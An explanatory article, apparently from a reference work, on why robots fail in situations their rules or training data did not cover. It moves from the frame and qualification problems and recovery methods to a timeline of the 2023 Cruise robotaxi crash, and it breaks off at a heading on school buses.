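# Robot failure in unanticipated situations and the limits of rule-based and learned control

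## What an unanticipated situation is

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and moves itself or something else. Factories have used robots for decades on tasks that vary little. Engineers now also put them on public roads, in warehouses and, still mostly on trial, in homes, where people, pets, furniture and light change without notice. Robots in these places usually work well under the conditions their builders prepared them for, but often fail under others. Explaining why requires a few terms, which safety engineers and machine-learning researchers do not always use in the same way.

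A household robot with wheels, two arms and a camera is instructed to put a cup in a kitchen cupboard. On an ordinary day, it picks up the cup, drives to the cupboard, opens the door and sets the cup on the shelf. On other days, the door handle comes off in its gripper, the door is locked, or a small child takes the cup halfway across the room.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

The robot runs a loop that may repeat many times a second. Its sensors deliver readings, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints. The controller turns those readings, and sometimes a memory of earlier ones, into an action. Motors carry out the action, the kitchen changes a little, and the sensors deliver new readings.

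Researchers usually call a learned controller a policy. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function π: (S, C) → A, where S is the set of states the robot can observe, C is an optional context such as a written instruction, and A is the set of actions. For one of the paper's robots, an action is seven numbers: three small displacements of the gripper, three small rotations, and a value between 0 and 1 that closes or opens the fingers. The policy returns seven numbers for any image, including one of a gripper holding a handle with no door attached.

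Rule-based control uses conditions, procedures, models or plans that people wrote down. Karapinar, Altan and Sariel-Talay (2012), in *A Robust Planning Framework for Cognitive Robots*, describe a typical planner. Each action has lists of its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. The robot may apply an action o in state s only if every precondition of o holds in s, and the new state is s′ = add(o) ∪ (s \ del(o)). For "open the door", the preconditions might be that the robot is at the cupboard, the door is closed and one gripper is free. The action deletes "door closed" and adds "door open". The planner chains actions together until they reach the goal, "cup in cupboard".

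That list includes no condition about a lock, so when the door is locked, the plan meets every listed condition but fails when the robot tries it in the kitchen. AI researchers call the difficulty of listing every condition an action depends on the qualification problem. It is related to but distinct from the frame problem, which is the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged. Karapinar and colleagues therefore add a monitor that compares the observed result of each action with the intended one. If the two don't match, the robot tries the action again with a different grasp or path. After a set number of failed attempts, it abandons the action and looks for another plan.

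Learned control replaces the written lists with a function that training fits to data.

- In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often by teleoperation, which means steering the robot directly from a distance. Training then adjusts the policy until it reproduces the recorded actions when it receives the recorded observations.
- In reinforcement learning, the policy tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for each, and training shifts it towards actions that bring a high total. This takes a great many attempts, so engineers often run them in simulation and move the finished policy to a real robot. Santhanam and colleagues did this for an arm that reaches for a door handle.
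- A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its builders usually start from a network already trained on pictures and text and continue with robot demonstrations, so that one model can attempt many tasks. "Put the cup in the cupboard" would simply be part of its input.

Most deployed robots combine hand-written and learned parts. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and motor control, several of which contain learned components. It contrasts the drone with a household arm whose single network maps observations to actions. Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls current robotaxi services a hybrid of computer and human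 driver, because remote staff help with decisions when the software's confidence is low. A kitchen robot might use a learned detector to find the cup, a hand-written planner to order the steps, and a hand-written force limit to stop the arm when it pushes too hard. One of these parts may handle an event that another cannot.

### What makes a situation unanticipated

An unanticipated situation is one for which neither the design nor the training data supplied a suitable response. Under this definition, it does not matter how strange the situation looks or whether anyone thought of it. Other definitions in the literature use different criteria.

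*NovPhy* (2023), which presents a test of physical reasoning, reports that a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, defines a novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in an agent's model of the world. The locked door fits this definition well, because the planner's model contained the unwritten assumption that closed doors open. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) uses a narrower definition, in which novelties are things whose workings the agent cannot derive by reasoning or from experience, and which bring the execution of a plan to an impasse. *NovGrid* (2022) classifies novelties by their effect on the best available solution. A "barrier" lengthens it, as when somebody locks a cupboard for the first time and the key is in a drawer. A "shortcut" shortens it, and a "delta" leaves its length the same, as when a door needs a different key from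 before.

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) raises the question of whether a visible change counts if it makes no difference to the task. Under the definition above, it does not. A cup with an unfamiliar pattern is new to the robot, but if the usual grasp works, the design or the data did supply a response. The same work contends that no list of possible changes can capture novelty, because anything one can enumerate is a closed world. In the kitchen example, a designer who has read about the handle, the lock and the child can prepare the robot for all three, but the next unanticipated situation will be one that was not on the list.

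Driverless-car engineers speak of "edge cases", and Koopman has changed how he defines the term. In workshop slides, Koopman (2018) described edge cases as "the stuff you didn't think of", where "you" means the designers. His later essay defines an edge case as anything the training data lacks or under-represents, however common people may think it. Koopman (2026) applies the same test to physical AI generally. Each definition is too narrow by itself for a hybrid robot. The earlier one excludes the locked door that everybody discussed but nobody prepared for, and the later one is of little use for a planner that never had any training data.

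Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, compare what is unknown to the engineers, to the vehicle as a whole and to one learned model inside it. A model trained without examples of pedestrians in a certain kind of clothing may miss them, although every engineer knows that such clothes exist. A laser scanner may detect a pedestrian whom the camera model misses, and the car may still drive on because its software gives the camera priority. A learned model can also generalise correctly to a case that no engineer considered.

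### Rare cases, broken parts, stated limits and shifted data

A rare situation can still be anticipated. If the designers wrote "when the door does not open, leave the cup on the counter", the robot has a response ready even if it meets a locked cupboard only once in ten years. But designers and training data are more likely to miss rare situations. Koopman compares training data to a million lottery tickets, which will probably not include a million-dollar prize. He expects driving to have a "heavy tail", meaning so many individually improbable events that their combined risk is too large to ignore. Some of these events are unusual only in how they combine familiar things. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole both involve a person and a stop sign, but a car has to treat them differently.

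A hardware fault is a defect in the robot itself, such as a dead wrist motor. Designers foresee many of these faults and build in a response, such as cutting power to the arm. But a robot can meet an unanticipated situation even when every part works. The car industry has separate standards for the two problems. Madala and Do explain that ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers cars that work as built but still get into danger. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not hazardous, and calls for manufacturers to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios.

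The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its wording from a standard for driving automation and mentions environment, geography, time of day, and road and traffic characteristics. The kitchen robot's maker might specify level floors, adequate light and cups weighing up to one kilogram. Developers can fully prepare for a system leaving its domain. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* calls for evidence that a vehicle detects when the conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. But being inside the domain guarantees little, since all three kitchen mishaps can happen on a level floor in good light. GRVA's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, written for proposed United Nations rules on automated driving, likewise lists design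 domains separately from performance in nominal, critical and failure situations.

Distribution shift is a statistical notion. Let x be what the sensors deliver and y the correct output. Training examples come from a distribution P_train over pairs (x, y), and the robot in use meets pairs from P_test. A shift has occurred when the two distributions differ. Sinha and colleagues distinguish several forms, which are easy to find in a kitchen:

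- Covariate shift changes p(x) but leaves p(y | x) alone. The robot trained in daylight and now works in the evening.
- Label shift changes p(y) but leaves p(x | y) alone. The new household owns many more cups, and fewer glasses, than the training kitchens did.
- Concept shift changes the relation between x and y. The family has moved the cups to the other cupboard, so the same image now calls for a different action.

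A distribution shift does not always cause problems, as the patterned cup showed, and problems can also occur without one. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model may predict badly on rare inputs even when P_test equals P_train, because a finite sample contains few or none of them. Suppose that a handle comes off once in 100,000 openings, both in the training kitchens and everywhere else. A few thousand demonstrations will almost certainly include no such case. They also note that researchers have no agreed precise definition of "out-of-distribution", the usual label for inputs unlike the training data.

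The following cases, all invented for the kitchen robot, show the notions coming apart.

| Event | Did designers foresee it? | Is it in the training data? | Is a suitable response ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is locked, and a written rule covers this | Yes | No | Yes |
| The door is locked; designers discussed it but left it out to save time | Yes | No | No: unanticipated |
| A child takes the cup, as once happened during a recorded demonstration | No | Yes | Possibly, if training captured what the demonstrator did |
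| A wrist motor dies, and a safety routine cuts the power | Yes | No | Yes |
| The lights go out, which ends the design domain, and the robot stops | Yes | No | Yes |
| The handle comes off | No | No | No: unanticipated |

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of systems that people can justifiably trust, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error.

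On the day the handle breaks, the loose screw is a fault outside the robot. It can do harm only because the software treats holding the handle as holding the door, an internal fault that Avižienis and colleagues call a vulnerability. The arm swings back with the handle in its gripper, and the robot's memory now contains an error, the entry "door open". The error is latent as long as no check exposes it. The failure occurs when the other arm pushes the cup against the closed door and breaks the cup. If a camera check had corrected the entry in time, there would have been a fault and an error but no failure.

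Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by the system's purpose rather than the wording of its specification. A robot that pulls the cup out of the child's hands and puts it in the cupboard has done exactly what its instruction required, but any parent would call this a failure. The fault then lies in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues accept that such verdicts can be disputed and may require judgement.

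Recovery means returning from a state in which the current course of action no longer works to one from which the robot completes the original task. A computer can sometimes recover by restoring a saved earlier state, but restoring a robot's memory doesn't repair the broken handle in the kitchen, so the robot usually has to find another way to do the task. Karapinar and colleagues give the example of an object too heavy to lift. The robot will drop it again if it repeats the lift, but pushing the object may work. A fallback is a more limited, preset response, such as stopping or calling a person, for when normal control can't be trusted. For example, a robot that meets the locked door has used a fallback if it leaves the cup on the counter, and has recovered if it finds the key and puts the cup away.

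### Robustness, noticing and recovery

Three abilities can keep the cup from ending up on the floor, and a robot may have any one of them without the others.

A robot is robust to a change, in the sense used here, if the change does not disturb it. Avižienis and colleagues use "robustness" more broadly, to mean dependability in the face of any external fault. If a door handle has worked a little loose and the robot's usual pull still opens the door, the robot is robust to the loose handle, but it has not detected the problem. Avižienis and colleagues warn that systems that silently compensate for faults can hide a gradual loss of their safety margin. In this example, the robot may keep opening the door every day, with the loosening undetected, until the handle's screw falls out.

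Noticing means detecting that something is wrong. Santhanam and colleagues built a detector that stores image features from normal runs of a policy. During use, it measures the distance from the current image to the nearest stored one and raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a threshold. Because it measures difference from normal, a harmless novelty can set it off. It can also miss a fault that leaves the image unchanged. For example, a locked door looks just like an unlocked one. This is an instance of partial observability, in which the current sensor reading does not contain everything the right action depends on. Koopman regards noticing as a large unsolved problem for robotaxis, since learned models tend to be overconfident in cases they lack training for.

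Detecting an anomaly does not complete the task, so Santhanam and colleagues made recovery a separate module. Their robot first pauses for a few seconds. If the anomaly persists, it moves its arm slightly at random, then resets to a starting position from which the policy is likely to succeed and tries again. Pausing is enough when a passer-by has blocked the camera, but none of these steps will open a lock.

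After detecting a novelty, a robot has to work out what it is before it can choose a suitable response. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) represents this process as a pair (c, r), where c is a characterisation of the novelty in terms the agent already has and r is a response that depends on c. If the agent can't characterise the novelty, it takes a default response. When the child takes the cup, the fingers of the gripper close on nothing. If the robot characterises this as "the cup has fallen", it will start searching the floor, but if it characterises it as "a person has taken the cup", it can wait or ask for the cup back.

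## Why written rules run out

The kitchen robot pulled at a locked door because nobody had listed "the door is unlocked" as a condition for opening it. An engineer can add that line in a minute, but the next door may be painted shut or blocked by a chair. Since the 1960s, logicians have studied whether such a list can ever be complete and what else a written description of an action leaves out.

### Three gaps in the description of an action

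A description of an action has to state when the action is possible, what it changes and what it leaves unchanged. Logicians use "fluent" for a fact that can change over time, such as "the door is open".

The frame problem, which concerns what an action leaves unchanged, goes back to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, as McCarthy notes in the draft *The Frame Problem Today* (1987). Suppose a robot's description says only that pulling the handle makes the door open. Ordinary logic can't establish from this whether a cup on the counter is still there afterwards. Somebody has to add a statement that if the cup was on the counter before the pull, it is there afterwards, and similar statements for the kettle, the chairs and the colour of the walls. These statements are called "frame axioms". With A actions and F fluents (facts that can change), a robot may need about 2 · A · F of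 them, according to Soutchanski's *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (2025), because each pair of action and fluent can need one statement for facts that stay true and another for facts that stay false. A modest robot with 20 actions and 50 fluents could need 2,000 statements, nearly all of them trivial.

A single general rule can't replace many specific ones. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered the rule that anything blue stays blue, which is false if someone paints a blue object another color.

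The locked door is an example of the qualification problem, which concerns when an action is possible. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates the problem with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. More requirements can be added until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and a reader can still think of another. McCarthy also imagines giving somebody the puzzle about three missionaries and three cannibals who have to cross a river in a boat for two. The person suggests a bridge, then a helicopter, then a winged horse. When told the intended solution, the person objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle's wording doesn't rule out any of these possibilities.

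The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. Dennett describes making a turkey sandwich and carrying the plate to the table. If a program assumes that an action changes only what its description mentions, and the description of carrying mentions only the plate, the program will conclude that the turkey is still in the kitchen. A programmer can fix the definition of "carry", but then has to decide what happens to a fly on the sandwich. Actions can also have different effects when performed together. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, cite the example of a table with a glass of water on it, where lifting one end and then the other has a different result from lifting both at once.

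### The part that logicians have solved

Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a compact way to state what stays the same. His method uses the situation calculus, a logical language in which a situation is a history of actions. S₀ is the starting situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Each fluent F gets one "successor-state axiom":

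F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ [F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s)]

Here γ⁺ covers every way an action can make F true, and γ⁻ covers every way an action can make F false. In words, F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

Soutchanski applies this to toy blocks. The robot has two actions, move(x, y), which puts block x on block y, and moveToTable(x). The axiom for "x is on y" is:

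on(x, y, do(a, s)) ↔ a = move(x, y) ∨ [on(x, y, s) ∧ a ≠ moveToTable(x) ∧ ¬∃z (a = move(x, z))]

Suppose block A is on B, block D is on E, and nothing is on C. The robot carries out move(A, C), and the axiom determines the answer to each question in turn.

- Is A on C? Yes, because the action is move(A, C).
- Is A still on B? No. It was on B before, but the action has the form move(A, z), with z = C.
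- Is D still on E? Yes. It was on E before, and the action moves D neither to the table nor onto another block.

The last answer would otherwise have needed a frame axiom. If an engineer later gives the robot a paint action, D stays on E for the same reason, without anyone writing anything new about it. Soutchanski counts F + A axioms in total, excluding the statements that actions with different names are different. The robot with 20 actions and 50 fluents therefore needs 70 axioms instead of 2,000.

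The saving depends on an assumption that Soutchanski calls causal completeness: the axiom must include every way the fluent can change. If a child lifts D off E, no action in the robot's list has occurred, so the robot's model still has D on E. Brachman and Levesque (2005) name this among the limits of the basic situation calculus, which can represent only known actions, not hidden outside actions or unnamed events. Soutchanski accordingly says that the method solves the frame problem "sometimes". It works for simple actions that happen one at a time, have definite results and produce no hidden side effects. In simpler cases, an engineer can often handle ramifications by working out the indirect effects and writing them in by hand. For preconditions, the lecture ignores the "minor" qualifications and assumes that the written ones are complete, which sets the qualification problem aside.

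Within those limits, logicians regard the matter as settled, and Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues write that standard frameworks solve the classical problems of representing actions. The dispute is about a broader, philosophical problem, which *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* separates from the technical frame problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes it as the difficulty of explaining how a system can, without magic, be sensitive to what is relevant in its present context. A robot may have a correct record of every fact it needs and still fail to use the right one.

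### Dennett's robots and the bomb

Dennett introduced this broader problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. It has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb explodes while it is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to its list of things to ignore.

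R1 suffers from the ramification problem, which better axioms might solve. R1D1 and R2D1 have the axioms but no way to reach the useful ones first. Dennett argues that better knowledge would not help them. He supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of everything its actions might cause, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon as it moves. R1D1 would still have to find that number among all the others before the bomb exploded. In Dennett's view, a robot needs to ignore most of what it knows without first examining it.

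The story does not prove that a machine with written rules cannot do this. It describes three designs, two of which go through implications one at a time. A fourth robot might file its facts by object and look up what else is on a wagon before pulling it. Dennett discusses a proposal of this kind by the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, who gave programs stored outlines of typical situations, called frames or scripts. An outline for a restaurant would direct a program's attention to menus and bills. Dennett thought such programs did fairly well when events followed the outline or an anticipated variation on it. When events did not, the programs typically could not recover gracefully, and a designer had to add a provision for the new case. The outlines reduce the search, but people still have to write them, and like other written rules, they do not cover situations their writers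 failed to anticipate.

### How many cases there are

Suppose an engineer identifies 20 yes/no conditions that matter to the cupboard task, such as whether the door is locked, the handle is loose, the cup is full, the floor is wet and a child is nearby. If the conditions are independent, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The engineer would need more than eight years to go through them at one minute each, working eight hours a day, 250 days a year. Ten more conditions would multiply the number of combinations by 1,024.

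Nobody writes a separate rule for every combination of conditions. A rule that mentions one of 20 yes-or-no conditions and ignores the other 19 covers 524,288 combinations at once. "If the cup is full, keep it upright" is good advice whether or not the floor is wet. The number of combinations matters only to the extent that conditions interact. "If the door sticks, pull harder" is a sensible rule unless a child is leaning on the cupboard. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, which a team could check in a few days, but some interactions involve three or four conditions, and an engineer can't tell in advance which conditions a rule can safely ignore.

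The calculation also assumes that these 20 conditions are the only ones that matter, and checking their combinations will not reveal any that are missing.

### How working robots manage

Engineers usually write a plan for the normal case, add checks during the task to see whether the plan is working, and give the robot something to do if it isn't. An early example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that SRI built in California in the late 1960s. It moved between rooms and pushed boxes. According to Dennett, the first version operated in a world so simple that it could go through all its frame axioms. Its later planner, STRIPS, took the shortcut of assuming that an action changes only what its description mentions.

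That assumption will sometimes be wrong, so Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson added execution monitoring, which they described in 1972. For each point in a plan, Shakey's program stored the facts on which the rest of the plan depended. After an action, it found the latest point whose facts all held and continued from there. In the kitchen, the last step needs only a cup in the gripper and an open door. If somebody has already opened the door, the robot skips opening it, and if the cup has slipped back onto the counter, the robot picks it up again. If there is no point whose facts all hold, the robot makes a new plan to reach the goal. The robot can recover without identifying why the cup slipped, but it depends on sensors that show where the cup is.

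Many industrial programs use a state machine, which is a set of states and the events that move the program between them. *Error management for robot programming* (Smith and Gini, 1992) describes a state machine that could extend itself, built for an IBM robot arm that handled machine parts. The user described only the normal task of grasping a part, lifting it and putting it down. Software turned this into a state machine in which each state could hold a command, the facts that should be true on entry and the expected result. The robot monitored only the sensors that mattered in its current state. When a reading signalled an error, a separate program updated its model of the workplace, planned a repair and added new states to the machine. The robot could fetch a replacement for a lost part or drop an unwanted one into a bin because the programmer had declared in advance that a third part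 was a spare and had entered the bin's position.

Smith and Gini wanted an alternative to the usual practice of trying to anticipate each error and writing a procedure for it. They report that programs written this way consist mostly of code for detecting and recovering from errors. They cite a common belief among robotics engineers that less than 20 per cent of the code describes the robot's task. Nobody appears to have measured this figure, which dates from about 1990. The reasons they give for the amount of error-handling code still apply. Parts slip, jam and go missing in many ways, the same sensor reading can have several causes, and an error may become apparent only long after it happened. A small change to the robot or the task can force large changes to the program. They also cite a proof that automatically generating a complete set of recovery routines is undecidable, meaning no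 algorithm can do it in every case.

Smith and Gini describe a more direct design in a sheep-shearing robot from James Trevelyan's group. A specific sensor pattern identified each failure and triggered a specific recovery. This kept the system simple but limited it to failures that its sensors could explicitly detect.

Behaviour trees, which robotics took over from video games, organise such responses so that engineers can rearrange them easily. The program starts at the top of the tree many times a second and works down its branches, and each branch returns "success", "failure" or "still running". A sequence node runs its branches in order and fails as soon as one of them fails. A fallback node tries its branches in order until one succeeds. For the cupboard, a fallback node might have three branches:

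1. Pull the handle.
2. Hook a finger behind the edge of the door and pull.
3. Leave the cup on the counter and tell the owner.

When the handle comes off, the first branch fails and the robot goes on to the second. The engineer did not have to foresee a loose screw, because the second branch runs whenever the robot detects that the first has failed, whatever the cause. But it also runs when the first branch fails because a child is leaning on the door, and in that case the robot should not pull at all.

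In June 2015, 23 teams brought robots for disaster work to Pomona, California, for the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. The teams knew and had practised all but one of the tasks. People supervised the robots over a radio link that the organisers deliberately made unreliable. Three teams completed all eight tasks. Many robots fell over, some at the door or while getting out of the vehicle.

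A weak motor or a wrong command from an operator can also bring a robot down, so a fall alone does not show that a rule was missing. The designs of the successful robots are more informative. The winner, from the South Korean institute KAIST, could kneel and roll on wheels built into its legs. This removed most of the balance problem on flat ground, so its designers needed fewer rules for keeping it upright. CHIMP, a robot from Carnegie Mellon University that finished third, fell on the first day and got up again.

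### Does some situation defeat every rule?

These difficulties suggest a general argument against control by written rules:

1. Whether a written rule leads to the right action depends on an open-ended set of conditions.
2. Any list of conditions that people write is finite.
3. Therefore some situation satisfies everything on the list and still defeats the rule.

Nobody disputes the second premise, but a finite text can cover an unlimited number of cases. The rule "If the door does not open, for whatever reason, leave the cup on the counter" covers every reason the door might stay shut. The argument works against rules meant to guarantee success, such as "if these conditions hold, pulling will open the door", but it is much weaker against rules that only require the robot to stop. Whether stopping is good enough depends on the robot. A cup left on the counter does no harm, but a car that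 stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over.

The conclusion also doesn't establish how often a rule will fail. A rule that fails once in a century of kitchen work may be acceptable. The same argument applies to recorded demonstrations, because any set of them is finite too. Dennett points out that intelligent people regularly overlook obvious flaws in their plans, and suggests that they manage by checking their progress often.

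**Default reasoning.** McCarthy accepts that the list is incomplete and asks how a program can act sensibly anyway. He proposes writing the rule with an explicit exception:

∀x, y, s: [∀z ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s)] → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s))

Under this rule, x will be on y after the move unless something prevents it. Other statements list what can prevent a move, such as one of the objects not being a block or having something on top of it. Circumscription then lets the program conjecture that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If new facts show that something is on top of the block, the program withdraws its conclusion that x will be on y. Ordinary logic can't do this, because adding facts never invalidates a conclusion that already follows.

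Default reasoning answers the sea monster objection, since a program no longer has to rule out every obstacle before it acts. But the robot will still pull at the locked door. McCarthy says the conclusion is correct only if the program has considered all the relevant facts, and that somebody on a real riverbank should treat it as a hypothesis. Default reasoning therefore needs a monitor like Shakey's to catch its mistakes.

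A model can also give the probability that an action will fail instead of listing the causes. In an example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, shutting down a computer switches it off with probability 0.9 and leaves it on with probability 0.1. They note that a layperson may treat the outcome as chance, while an expert can say when the computer will stay on. A robot with such a model can prepare for failure, but it often needs to know the cause before it can choose a remedy. McCarthy objected that people think of the normal case before they even consider bridges and sea monsters, let alone assign probabilities to them.

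**Planning from goals.** A planner given a goal can combine actions in an order that nobody wrote down. This considerably weakens the argument that written rules run out, because the rules now need to describe only single actions. If a chair blocks the way to the cupboard, a robot with a "push" action can plan to move the chair. But it can use only the actions and facts in its vocabulary. Unless it can represent whether the cupboard is locked and has an action for turning a key, it will not plan to fetch the key, even if the key is in plain view. Planning also takes time, which a robot holding a slipping cup may not have.

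In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed behaviour-based robots, which have no central model of the world. He built them from layers of simple behaviours, each of which connected sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer steered the robot away from obstacles, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A robot that doesn't store a chair's location doesn't have to update it when somebody moves the chair, so this design avoids much of the frame problem.

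This works well when the sensors show what the robot needs to know. It suits a robot vacuum cleaner, which can handle almost any obstacle by turning away. It helps less with a lock that the sensors don't show, or with a cup that belongs in a particular cupboard. Each behaviour is still a rule that somebody wrote, and it can fail in the same way. Dennett's example of a rigid creature is the Sphex wasp, which repeats its burrow check until it is exhausted.

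The remaining reply is to dispute the first premise by restricting the robot's environment. In a factory, engineers can clamp each part in place, keep the lighting constant, and put up a fence with a gate that cuts the power when opened. Few conditions then matter, and workers can check them. Smith and Gini observed that robots did well at painting and spot welding, while assembly, where parts slip and jam, remained difficult. Millions of industrial robots are now in use, and many still work in restricted environments like these.

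This reply has the best record of the four, but people have to maintain the conditions, and they can't fence off a family home or a public road. They can still restrict some conditions there. The owner of the kitchen robot, for example, could fit sturdy handles and leave one cupboard unlocked. An operational design domain also sets limits on paper, but it doesn't physically keep anything out as a fence does.

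### Dreyfus on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held not only that written lists are incomplete but that skill does not consist of rules at all. In the account he developed with his brother Stuart, a learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has given, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without consulting any rule. If this is right, engineers who ask experts for their rules will get the rules beginners use, and adding exceptions to those rules will not produce expertise. Wheeler connects this to the frame problem, which on Dreyfus's analysis arises partly because AI researchers assume that intelligent behaviour depends on internal representations of the world.

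Dennett answers with the example of making a midnight snack. Someone who makes it out of habit would still stop on hearing that the turkey was poisoned. That person must therefore use such information, consciously or not, because otherwise the sensible behaviour would be luck or magic. Dennett concludes that everyone faces the frame problem, and that AI researchers deserve credit for discovering it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that skill needs no information processing, but it does not show that the processing takes the form of rules that a person could write down. Dreyfus may well be right that it does not.

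Even so, machines may not need to work the way human experts do. Dennett compares some AI methods to wheels, which work very well although almost no animal has them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with criteria that its designers had largely built by hand, and few people believe that grandmasters think like that. But chess is an extremely restricted environment, because nothing off the board can change the position. In a less restricted environment such as a kitchen, Dreyfus's account gives engineers a reason to prefer learned control, since a function fitted to demonstrations may capture skills that the demonstrator could not put into words, though only from the situations that the demonstrator happened to meet.

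## Driverless cars and situations their rules did not fit

Companies have run driverless taxis on American streets for several years, and regulators can require an explanation when something goes wrong, so failures on public roads are better documented than failures in kitchens. The cases here involve Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that later shut down, and Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Both companies' cars combined learned components with preset responses and had remote staff to help them. Engineers had prepared responses to collisions, school buses and broken traffic lights, but the cars still failed when the software selected the wrong response, when too many cars needed help at once, or when a police officer replaced the usual rule with another.

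### Cruise: pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) as it moved to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two firms' reports.

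| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crosswalk. The Cruise car is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −7.7 | The software predicts that she will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software stops tracking her, and from then on recognises her only intermittently. |
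| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would avoid her. |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. The software registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving. |
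| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a mode that slows the car. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good. |

The Cruise car misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Pulling over was supposed to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. That would have been reasonable if another vehicle had scraped the car's door, because a car standing in a traffic lane might have been in the way of the next vehicle.

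The software used the objects it had tracked just before the impact to work out where the impact was. By then the woman was so close to the front of the car that the car's body largely hid her from the laser scanners. The car was already in the kerb lane, and Koopman adds that a mapping error contributed to the car setting off again. A camera on the left side showed her lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

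A much simpler rule limited the harm. The woman's body held the car back until a wheel spun, and the software detected the slip and slowed the car to a stop, without any information about why the wheel was slipping. Quinn Emanuel estimated in its report that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise staff described the scenario as an "insane hypothetical", and the chief executive called it an extremely rare event. Koopman answers that driverless cars are bound to meet accidents that other people cause, and that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. His argument is stronger, because a rule could have covered this case without describing the specific crash. It would have been enough for the car to stay put after any collision until someone had established where every pedestrian was. Exponent itself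 accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. In this case the staff connected within five seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. He suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars stranded in traffic may have encouraged the company to make its cars move off so quickly.

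The technical record comes mostly from investigators paid by Cruise, and Exponent's report is heavily redacted in places. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, the DMV's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging when it met with the department the morning after the crash.

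### Two sensible rules at a school bus

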